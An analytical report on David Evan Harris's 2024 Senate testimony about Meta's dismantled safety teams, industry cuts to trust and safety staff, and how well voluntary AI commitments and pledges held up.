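# David Evan Harris's 2024 Senate testimony on dismantled trust and safety teams

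## Who is David Evan Harris, and what did he tell the Senate?

David Evan Harris is a researcher and lecturer on technology policy at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked at Facebook, now called Meta, from 2018 to 2023. On 17 September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that the two safety teams he had belonged to no longer existed. He spent most of his testimony arguing that technology companies will not regulate themselves, so Congress should pass binding laws on artificial intelligence.

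"Trust and safety" is what online companies call the staff who write and enforce their rules against abuse, fraud, manipulation and other harm to users. Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which the company broke up in December 2020, did this work on election interference and political misuse of the platform. Meta's Responsible AI team, which the company split up in November 2023, looked for harms in the company's own AI systems, such as bias against one group of people. Harris called both safety teams, but only Civic Integrity fits the usual meaning of trust and safety. The difference matters because he moves from these two teams to a claim about trust and safety staff everywhere.

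Harris named two voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires companies to keep and no regulator enforces. The biggest AI developers signed the first, the White House Voluntary AI Commitments, in July 2023. Later, 27 companies signed the second, an accord in Munich against the deceptive use of AI in the 2024 elections, as a senator recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing.

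### A former insider with bills pending

Harris trained as a sociologist and spent the ten years before Facebook at the Institute for the Future, where he was research director. At Facebook and Meta he managed teams of quantitative and qualitative researchers, according to *David Evan Harris*, a profile by CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Their subjects included election integrity, misinformation, hate speech, the online safety of activists and politicians, and later fairness and accountability in AI. *David Harris*, his author page at the law and policy site Just Security, gives his title as research manager and adds a third team, Social Impact, which he did not mention in his testimony. He was therefore close to the work but some way below the executives who set staffing levels.

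After leaving Meta, Harris publicly criticized some of what the company was doing. In 2023 he wrote an opinion piece for The Guardian about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released in partly open form. CITRIS reported that he warned anyone with enough computing hardware could run it with no safety systems in place. By June 2024, regulators and politicians were consulting him about AI and elections, according to Miller (2024) in *Privacy Corner*.

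At the time of the hearing, Harris taught AI ethics and civic technology at Berkeley's Haas School of Business, held the university title of Chancellor's Public Scholar, and advised the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. He was also senior policy advisor to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a civil society group that drafts and promotes state legislation. For that group, he had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people or events). Both bills were then awaiting the governor's signature.

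Harris testified as an advocate as well as a former insider. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) offered the two California bills as a framework for federal regulation too, and he was open about recommending his own work. Senator Josh Hawley thanked the witnesses for lacking the financial interest of the executives who had testified before them. That seems fair, but Harris still had a stake in the bills. His stake doesn't affect whether Meta's teams still existed, which anyone can check, but it matters more for his judgement of which laws would help.

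Harris's reasons for leaving Meta are less clear than Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested at the hearing. Blumenthal, who was presiding, said all the witnesses had left AI companies over concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. Harris gave no such reason in his written testimony or in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record of the hearing. Another witness, William Saunders, said he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own. Harris said only that binding regulation had been his priority since Meta.

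Harris did not correct Blumenthal, but he had little chance to. Blumenthal went straight on to ask about another person's resignation from OpenAI, two of the other witnesses answered, and then a senator returning from another hearing took over the questioning. Later Blumenthal described the panel more loosely, as people who had left companies or dissociated themselves from them "in one way or another". That description fits what Harris said about himself. Blumenthal's earlier, stronger claim may be true, but the evidence for it is his own statement.

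### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that two-year Congress, according to the advance notice from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the first, in May 2023.

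Altman was fairly typical of the guests. Leach (2026) studied the whole 2023–2024 series in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The September panel was an attempt to hear from people who knew the companies but no longer had to defend them.

Three other witnesses testified with Harris:

- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023.
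- William Saunders had worked for three years at OpenAI on techniques for understanding and controlling AI systems, and resigned in February 2024.
- Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist known for introducing "model cards" that document what an AI model is for and how well it works, was chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Saunders and Mitchell by their former jobs at OpenAI and Google. It lists Harris by his positions in California, without mentioning Meta.

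### The framework on the table

Much of what Harris said makes sense only in light of the outline for a US AI law that Blumenthal and Hawley had published a year earlier. The outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), consists of five paragraphs of principles.

The senators' first proposal is licensing. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to stop the industry from capturing the regulator.

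The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue a company when its AI breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other recognisable harm. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the provision of US law that protects online companies from legal responsibility for what their users post, does not apply to AI.

Developers would also have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to mark deepfakes with watermarks or other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The remaining provisions concern export controls on advanced AI, human review of consequential automated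 decisions, and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The framework does not require companies to keep a trust and safety team or set a minimum size for one. The closest it comes is the licence conditions, which require a risk management programme that someone would have to run. Harris's evidence about dismantled teams therefore supported the framework indirectly, as a reason to distrust what companies do voluntarily.

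The outline had drawn both praise and criticism by then. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed it as a strong step at a hearing in September 2023, Conventus Law reported. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the same senators that audits, assessments and certifications are half-measures if lawmakers stop there, because they don't address whether a given AI system should exist at all.

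The framework was also still an outline. When the senators announced it, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, at the hearing with Harris, he said he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly". Witnesses could endorse the principles without defending any particular clause, and Blumenthal acknowledged this, saying he would not hold them to supporting the bill itself.

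### The opening statement

Harris spoke for roughly 700 words. He began by praising the framework, then said he had spent five years at Facebook and Meta on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, where he helped lead work to counter election interference, protect public figures and drive research on ethical AI. He then said, "Today, those two safety teams do not exist." He did not say when or why they were dismantled, or how many people had worked on them.

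In three short sentences, Harris extended the claim to the whole industry. He said that there had been striking changes in the past two years, that trust and safety teams had shrunk dramatically, and that secrecy was rising and transparency falling. He then moved on from the cuts, mentioned the California bills, and turned to the three points he wanted the senators to remember.

Harris's first point was that voluntary self-regulation does not work. He gave an example from his time at Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and lost ground to TikTok as a result. He also said there had been very little clear progress on the White House commitments and the elections accord. He argued that laws need the word "shall" because "may" leaves companies free to delay or do nothing.

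He then told the senators that their own framework and bills already contained many of the solutions. He singled out liability for AI companies and a requirement to embed provenance data that is hard to remove. Provenance data shows whether AI produced a piece of content. A visible label, a hidden watermark or a database of digital fingerprints can provide it.

Harris's last point was that there was still time. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by worrying that the horse was already leaving the barn, an image he took from Harris's written testimony. Harris answered that plenty of horses were still inside, including live audio deepfakes that could talk to millions of people at once and personalised phone calls spreading election disinformation. CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who was in the room, presents this image as the message of the whole panel.

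Judging by the time he gave it, Harris used the end of Meta's two teams as background and to establish where he had worked and why the senators should listen. He based his argument about self-regulation on other examples.

### The written testimony and the answers

The written version makes mostly the same points in about three pages. In it, Harris was milder about the White House commitments, which he called positive steps that were not enough, and he did not mention the elections accord. He was harsher about lobbyists, accusing them of arriving at the last minute to change every "shall" to a "may". His spoken statement used the two words without that accusation. He also argued in writing that AI companies do not even trust themselves, since most of their chief executives have publicly asked for regulation. Where the wording is in doubt, the written text is safer to rely on because the transcript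 contains errors, such as Blumenthal addressing a "Mr. Evans and Mr. Harrison".

Ten appendices follow. The first is a set of quotations from ten chief executives, including Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The others are articles and reports by various authors, on subjects from the race to release chatbots to the use of AI in running elections. Judging by the titles, only one deals directly with companies retreating from their safeguards, a report called *Big Tech Backslide* by the advocacy group Free Press. Any detailed support the testimony offers for an industry-wide decline is mainly in that report.

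Senators also asked Harris about watermarks, licensing, government pay and child sexual abuse material. Unprompted, he said Congress should not exempt an AI system from its laws merely because anyone can download it. He said that whether machines might soon match human intelligence was outside his field. His background was in bias, deepfakes and elections, and more recently harm to children, but he thought the same laws would help with both these problems and the dangers of human-level AI.

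He also recalled that early in his time at Facebook, an acquaintance said the Civic Integrity job sounded interesting but that they would never take one like it, because when the work succeeds, nothing happens, and that leaves nothing to put in a performance review. Mitchell said she had seen the same problem, and that it keeps people who work on safety out of the senior jobs where they could change a company's habits.

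Blumenthal first asked Harris whether all companies were shrinking their trust and safety teams. Harris referred him to the Free Press report, cited press reports that Elon Musk had let go of 81% of Twitter's staff, and named TikTok as a company that had been hiring, but did not mention Meta.

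## Were the safety teams dismantled as he said?

Harris was right that neither team existed by September 2024, and the company acknowledged breaking up both. But it moved most of each team's remaining members to other jobs.

"Dismantling" a team can mean abolishing it, reassigning its staff or dismissing them. When Harris said that the teams "do not exist", he claimed only that Meta had abolished them. If a company reassigns staff, it can say that their work continues under other managers, and outsiders have little means of checking this.

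### Civic Integrity

The Information first reported the team's break-up in December 2020, based on internal memos. Facebook was moving roughly 300 people into a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen. The team had been central to disputed decisions about posts by politicians such as Donald Trump, and about Facebook's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar.

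*In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021), a Bloomberg report, drew on documents that lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had given to Congress. Riley found that Facebook dispersed its election specialists while efforts to discredit the presidential election were intensifying. By mid-December it had also removed many of its election safeguards, though its election war room stayed open until after the inauguration. Facebook's later analysis found that staff had looked at individual rule-breaking posts and missed the harm done by the wider network of "Stop the Steal" groups. An intact Civic Integrity team might have caught this, but few people at the company had expected violence.

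Haugen, who had worked on the team, said in an interview for CBS News' *Whistleblower* that Facebook got rid of it because the election had passed without riots, and that the attack on the Capitol followed soon afterwards. When Facebook broke up the team, she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed to keep the platform from being dangerous.

Facebook replied that it had distributed the team's functions to other units, as MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'* also reported. Its written statement cited more than 40 teams and over 35,000 people working on safety and security, according to CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*. Rosen put the number of people at more than 40,000 by 2021 in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He did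 not mention the break-up of Civic Integrity, although he was the executive who had taken in its staff.

The 40,000 figure is a weak answer to Haugen, who was complaining about the loss of a particular unit. Rosen didn't break the figure down by job, and a company can add thousands of people to a total like that while leaving nobody with the authority to change how its products treat elections.

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) provides better evidence. MIT Technology Review published the investigation three months after the break-up. Facebook's press officers gave Hao a full list of its work on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. She found that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit the spread of misinformation. She wrote that none ever had, so the gap may well be older than the break-up.

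A spokesperson told Hao that Facebook spread this work among the teams with the relevant expertise. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, had told her nearly the opposite when she asked why he had created a central Responsible AI team. He said the company's best practice for an important and poorly defined problem was to have a dedicated team, and that "the central team is still needed" even as product teams take on more of the work. If Schroepfer was right, dispersing the specialists did some harm even if they all kept their jobs.

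### Responsible AI

The second team, Responsible AI, was much smaller. It began in April 2018 as the five-person Society and AI Lab, and Hao reported that it became Responsible AI in 2020 after merging with a data privacy team. International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* gives the founding year as 2019. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, the team had 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40, and had shrunk to about 25 before the split. Benzinga produced that article partly with AI tools, so the numbers are approximate, but the team was probably less than a seventh the size of Civic Integrity at its largest.

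Meta had already moved the Responsible AI team once. In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, Schroepfer's successor, announced that it would join the Social Impact team (Meta, 2022), which probably explains the third team on Harris's author page. Bosworth's reasoning contradicted Schroepfer's. He thought centralised AI teams had trouble getting their work into products, so he moved most of that work to the product groups.

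Meta had laid off some members of the team earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. International Business Times UK, again relaying Business Insider, reported that the layoffs left "a shell of a team" that had little control over its own actions and had to negotiate at length before it could put anything into practice. Benzinga described a shift towards legal compliance, which Jerome Pesenti, Meta's former head of AI, considered reasonable. The team did publish more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how Facebook and Instagram recommend content.

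In November 2023 Meta split up what was left of the team. Most members went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, Reuters (2023) reported. Meta said it wanted them closer to core product development, and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. It also said it continued to "prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development". Eight months earlier, Meta had told Fortune (2023) that ethics was still a cornerstone of its AI research.

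Meta first dismissed part of this team, then reassigned the rest and abolished the unit. Harris's sentence covers only the last of these steps, and Meta's statement about reassignment leaves out the earlier dismissals.

There is a reasonable case for the reassignment. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers work better when they understand each other's goals and constraints, but that a company still needs a separate layer of governance for risk, legal and compliance oversight. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta might be expecting new laws, which would make compliance more pressing than advice from an internal ethics team. Toner's testimony partly supports moving people closer to the product. She contrasted safety teams that help conceive a product with teams that receive it a couple of weeks before launch. But the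 reassigned staff probably lose some independence, because people inside a product group presumably answer to managers who want the product to ship.

Harris could also have cited Meta's Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who helped product teams look for possible harms in advance. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022 and said it would reassign most of its members but could not guarantee everyone a job, according to Fortune (2022).

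That was almost exactly two years before the hearing, and Harris placed the industry's decline in "the past two years". The cuts to Responsible AI fit that period, but Facebook broke up Civic Integrity nearly four years before he testified, at a time when it was reporting more safety staff each year. Harris didn't say the break-up was part of the recent decline, but he mentioned the two next to each other, and a senator could easily have thought it was.

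Meta has cut back further since the hearing. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook and Instagram would replace third-party fact-checking with Community Notes, which users write, starting in the United States. *Meta's Abandonment of Content Moderation and Fact Checking* (2025), by the advocacy group Free Press, called this a capitulation. The fact-checkers worked for outside organisations, so Meta could drop this safeguard without dismissing any of its own safety staff. In October 2025 the company cut 600 AI jobs while hiring for others, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025). That figure covers AI jobs in general and is not a count of lost safety staff.

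### The rest of the industry

Harris's main evidence for an industry-wide decline was *Big Tech Backslide*, which he called the most comprehensive study he had seen. Nora Benavidez, a lawyer at the nonprofit Free Press, wrote the study, and Free Press published it. Hendrix's transcript incorrectly lists the author as "The Free Press."

According to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back*, Benavidez reviewed policy changes, layoffs and reinstated accounts at Meta, Twitter and YouTube from November 2022 to November 2023. In its summary, Free Press (2023) counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that the three companies had removed. They had also let banned accounts return and stopped moderating some false claims about COVID and the 2020 election. Free Press judged Twitter the worst offender. The count treats minor and major rules alike, and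 Free Press was campaigning for the companies to reverse the changes, but outsiders can at least check policy changes.

The staffing number is harder to use because it covers all kinds of staff. Free Press said the three companies had laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors, "many" of them from trust and safety teams. Benavidez (2023) told Canada's Parliament that there had been massive cuts to trust and safety, ethical engineering, responsible innovation and content moderation, but gave no separate figure for them.

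The total of 40,000 seems to be roughly every layoff at Meta, Google and Twitter, including people at Google who had nothing to do with YouTube, let alone with safety. Meta announced about 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023, according to a timeline by the watchdog group Media Matters. Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut around 12,000 jobs, and Musk fired half of Twitter's 8,000 employees, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. These cuts add up to about 37,000.

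Some of the people who lost their jobs were certainly safety staff. Media Matters noted that Meta's second round of layoffs included people working on site security, privacy and integrity. The closest thing to a proper count is for YouTube. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that YouTube cut two of its five policy experts on hate speech and harassment, and two of its five on misinformation. The Daily Caller News Foundation called such staff "censorship teams" and Free Press wanted the companies to hire more of them, but both agreed that the cuts had happened.

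Harris's other number has the same problem. His 81% was of all "the staff of Twitter", and he did not say which report he meant. The figure is well above the half that the Daily Caller News Foundation gave, though both could be right if the higher one includes later departures. Applied to a workforce of 8,000, 81% would leave about 1,500 people. A company-wide percentage doesn't show whether Musk cut safety staff more or less deeply than the rest.

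Harris volunteered TikTok as an exception, saying it had hired many of the people the other companies let go. He was speaking from his own observation and gave no numbers. If he was right, the decline was not industry-wide, and some of the expertise those companies lost had moved to TikTok. The answer to Blumenthal's question was therefore no, and Harris deserves credit for giving it even though it weakened his case. Blumenthal still went on to talk about the companies' backsliding as if Harris had said yes.

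The evidence above is about social media, while the hearing was about AI. The evidence from AI developers is about individual teams. In 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that had tied its AI principles to product design but kept an Office of Responsible AI to write the rules, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft said its overall spending on this work was rising. Current and former employees said it no longer had a dedicated team to apply the principles to its products.

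Saunders testified that his former team at OpenAI, superalignment, no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Blumenthal pointed out that one of those leaders, Jan Leike, had joined Anthropic, a rival developer. Saunders had worked on the team and described what went wrong before it ended, so his testimony supports Harris's view of AI companies more strongly than the Free Press figures do.

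### Why the teams were weak while they existed

Blumenthal treated investment in these teams as the measure of a company's commitment to safety, but the witnesses gave him reasons to doubt that. Harris described performance reviews in which nobody gets credit for preventing a harm. He had also heard of people having to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, which is just as hard to prove.

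Hao found more direct pressure at Facebook, which tied reviews and pay to completed projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance from above. A former AI researcher told her that his team had proposed showing people with possible signs of depression less material likely to make them worse. Executives hesitated because it was hard to win support for anything that reduced engagement. Facebook said it could not find documentation of the proposal.

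Responsible AI's history fits this pattern. In its first months the team had few resources, and former employees told Hao that they struggled to win support for work that didn't help Facebook grow. In August 2018, Trump and other Republicans accused the platforms of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg met the team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, three weeks later, and AI bias became the team's top priority, with more money and staff. Hao concluded that executives favoured this work because it might help them avoid regulation that would slow the company's growth. Facebook rejected that account and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The team grew while it worked on a problem the executives had chosen, and it never had a mandate over the recommendation systems.

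Mitchell said at the hearing that having responsible AI and trust and safety teams is useful to companies "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that companies usually exclude these teams from critical decisions. Saunders said that OpenAI, for example, often settled on a release date with customers first and then decided how much safety work it could fit in.

This evidence suggests that the public lost less when Meta broke up its teams than Harris's opening statement implied, because the teams had little power. But it also means that Meta couldn't fix the problem just by rehiring the 300 people, who would return to the same performance reviews and executives.

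## Does his case against voluntary commitments hold?

Harris's case holds only in part. He told the senators that voluntary self-regulation "does not work" and called it a myth. The evidence supports the weaker claim that it works unevenly. Companies tend to keep the promises that suit their business, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have kept the others.

### Facebook, TikTok and "time well spent"

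Harris's first example was Facebook's 2018 drive for "time well spent", which meant fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. According to Hendrix's transcript, Harris said that TikTok filled the gap this left, and that Facebook and Instagram were now fighting to win back users with Reels, which he described as essentially the same viral videos. He drew the general rule that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place.

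TikTok did grow after Facebook began showing people fewer viral videos, but it had other advantages. It chose videos by predicting what each viewer would watch, so new users didn't need friends on the app. In 2018 it absorbed Musical.ly, which already had a large teenage audience, and the lockdowns of 2020 gave people more free time. Harris offered no evidence that people took up TikTok because of Facebook's change. The change may have helped TikTok somewhat, but one example can't show how much, or that the same thing happens in other markets.

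By Harris's own account, Facebook kept its promise, at least for a while. His example is therefore about the disadvantage of keeping a promise that competitors haven't made. A law that covered every platform would remove that disadvantage, although a US law limiting viral videos would probably raise First Amendment problems. Harris's criticism of TikTok is also awkward, since he later named it as the only company he had seen hiring safety staff.

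Toner gave better evidence about competition among AI companies. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to approve releases. Citing press reports, she said Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She also said OpenAI launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside the company worried it had not fully met its safety commitments. In both cases a company had a safeguard and a commercial reason to hurry. Toner added that people at several AI companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them slow down.

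### The bear

Harris then told a story that he said circulated in at least two of the biggest technology companies. The companies are running from a bear, which stands for senators and regulators. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only has to outrun one other. The transcript garbles the moral, but Harris explained that a company spends enough on trust and safety to point to another that is doing worse.

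Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive problem in the story. Suppose three companies spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million a year on safety, and a regulator fines only the lowest spender, by $100 million. The two higher spenders can cut their budgets to $11 million and still avoid the fine. But the lowest spender can then avoid it by spending $12 million, and the others have to respond. Spending could keep rising until one company decides that paying the fine is cheaper and stops spending on safety, which would let the other two cut back as well.

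The bear story doesn't quite prove what Harris wanted it to. If the fine is large and certain, the fear of coming last can make companies spend a lot on safety. But the amount they spend depends on the fine and on what other companies spend, and has little to do with how much harm their products cause. Harris's conclusion follows more easily when enforcement is weak or companies can agree to do less. Voluntary commitments carry no fine, only the risk of bad publicity and a possible future law.

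A binding minimum would change companies' incentives. Suppose a law requires each company to spend $40 million on safety and sets a $100 million fine for spending less. If the regulator catches more than two offenders in five, obeying is cheaper on average than spending nothing, whatever competitors do. A company gains nothing by pointing to a worse one. But companies would have no legal reason to spend more than $40 million, and spending is a poor measure of safety. A real law would have to set standards for testing or results, which are harder to write and check.

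Harris did not name the two companies where he had heard the story. Blumenthal still concluded that "all of the tech companies" were following this strategy, a much broader claim than Harris had made.

### The White House commitments

Companies made eight promises in the White House commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the trained parameters from theft, mark AI-made audio and images, and report what their models can and cannot do.

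Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Harris was not one of the authors.

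The average score was 52%, or 54% in a shorter conference version by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, Google 80%, and Meta and Amazon 67%. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024. If every company were doing just enough to stay ahead of the worst, most scores should be close to Apple's, but they aren't. The comparison is rough, though, because publishing a document takes less effort than making a product safer.

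The scores also varied widely between promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting the trained parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect a sensible reluctance to describe security measures in public. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology, although doing so would not have required revealing secrets.

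The companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which do the kind of work Harris used to do. Only Google and Inflection got credit for this commitment. Meta signed in July 2023 and split up its Responsible AI team four months later. Harris told the senators that the team no longer existed, but he didn't connect this to the commitment, which is so vague that Meta could claim to have kept it.

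A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

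The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House wanted. A company that promises to do what it had already planned will score well even though the promise didn't change its behavior.

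Supporters of the commitments see them as a first step. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. At the hearing, Senator Alex Padilla raised a voluntary arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic had just made to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell both welcomed this, though Toner expected that outsiders would find it hard to judge the arrangement because much of the testing would happen in private.

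Voluntary commitments can also lose force when the government changes. After the 2024 presidential election, only some of the 16 companies said explicitly that they would keep the promises they had made to the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

### The elections accord

The 27 companies that signed the elections accord in February 2024 made eight promises. They said they would try to prevent, detect and label deceptive AI content about elections, share what they learned, and be open with the public about their policies.

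Harris co-wrote an early critique of the accord for the Brennan Center, according to CyberScoop. The piece described the commitments as vague and entirely voluntary, with no benchmarks and no requirement to report progress, but it also argued that the accord could make a real difference if the companies followed through. Harris was less hopeful when he testified before the Senate seven months later.

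A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the results. Harris advised the centre, so this isn't a fully independent test of his view. The analysts used three sets of reports: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website, and replies to the centre's own request. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half reported through either of the other two channels. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of their commitments. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and TikTok, reported through all three channels.

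These figures measure how well companies reported their work more than how well they did it. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) states in its method notes that it accepted the companies' claims as true. Companies that submitted no report received 65.5% of the ratings for unmet commitments. A company could do good work and get a bad rating because it didn't submit a report, or get a good rating by exaggerating in detail.

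The emails that the Brennan Center (2025) published give a better sense of the range. Google described restricting the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer and requiring advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election ads, both changes that outsiders can see. When the centre asked Amazon about both the White House commitments and the elections accord, Amazon described its testing and watermarks but didn't mention elections.

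Companies had some reason to act without a law. When they signed the accord, Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said they had an interest in keeping their tools from undermining elections, PBS reported. But the accord covered only 2024. In June 2026 a coalition was still asking companies to commit to it for future elections, in a letter published by Verified Voting (2026), a group that works on election technology.

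### Child abuse images and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Late in the hearing, Harris gave his most detailed example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the AI company Runway created with funding from another, Stability AI. They trained it on data from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion online images and captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the index included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

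Harris told the senators that LAION's dataset, which is used to train AI image generators, contained thousands of child abuse images. That may be right if he was counting suspected images, since LAION later removed more than 2,000 links to suspected material, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

When the Stanford findings came out, their author, David Thiel, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, PBS reported. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where Mitchell worked, still offered version 1.5 eight months later. By then, that version was the site's most popular image generator, with more than 6 million downloads in a month.

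In August 2024, Harris and a co-author asked the companies about the model for IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face replied that it didn't tolerate child sexual abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer model, but it didn't explain why it still offered this model. Civitai, another site that hosts models, said it didn't know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Runway didn't reply.

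Runway then removed the model from Hugging Face. In the article, Harris and his co-author called this a triumph, "seemingly in response to our questions". Under oath, Harris was more careful and said it was perhaps because of him and perhaps not. Runway told reporters that it was a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. Harris may well have prompted the removal, since it came within days of his questions, but the timing is the only evidence.

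Harris testified that people had uploaded dozens more copies after the removal, and that Hugging Face and Civitai had chosen to leave other versions up. He asked why a site would let anyone upload a file with that name. Mitchell, testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known about this and wanted to follow up with him. She also said that looking for abuse images in a model's data can itself break the law, and that filtering risks removing legitimate content. Checking file names, as Harris suggested, would avoid the legal problem but miss any copy with a different name. Companies may therefore need legal protection when they search for abuse images, as well as a duty to do so.

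Harris presented the case as a failure of the Safety by Design principles, a child safety pledge that the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised in April 2024. He said the signatories included Stability AI, "C ai" in the transcript (probably Civitai) and, he believed, Hugging Face. He was wrong about Hugging Face. Thorn (2024) listed nine companies that had committed to the principles, including Stability AI and Civitai but not Hugging Face or Runway. Hugging Face had helped write the accompanying paper, but neither it nor Runway appears on a longer list that Thorn published later.

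The case is more complicated than Harris suggested. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 without having signed the pledge, and Stability AI said it had never released or maintained that version. Civitai is Harris's best example of a broken promise, because it had signed and promised to help limit the distribution of models that people use to make abuse images, yet it kept hosting this one. Hugging Face shows a different weakness of voluntary pledges, that a company can choose not to join.

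The pledge led to some progress, at least by the companies' own account. After the first year, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that the companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery. But Thorn also found that model-sharing sites did not consistently check uploads, which was the problem Harris had described.

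According to the full report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn had not audited any of what the companies reported. Some companies met their reporting duty by linking to existing documents. Google reported finding abuse material while preparing training data in 2025 and passing it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. About a year after signing, Anthropic reported that it was still setting up a system to check its training data against lists of known abuse images.

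### "Shall", "may" and the lobbyists

Harris's remaining argument concerned legislators' attempts to replace promises with laws. In California, he had seen lobbyists for individual companies and industry groups ask legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which makes a duty optional. He also said that civil society groups are told their bills are too bold and have to weaken them, sometimes many times.

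This account rests on Harris's word. He helped write two of the state's bills, so he was in a position to know, but he was also one of the people arguing over the text. At the hearing he didn't name a company or an amendment that would let anyone check his account. The effect of the two words also depends on where they appear. "The regulator may inspect" gives a public body a power it might otherwise lack, so a legislator can't judge a bill by counting how often each word is used.

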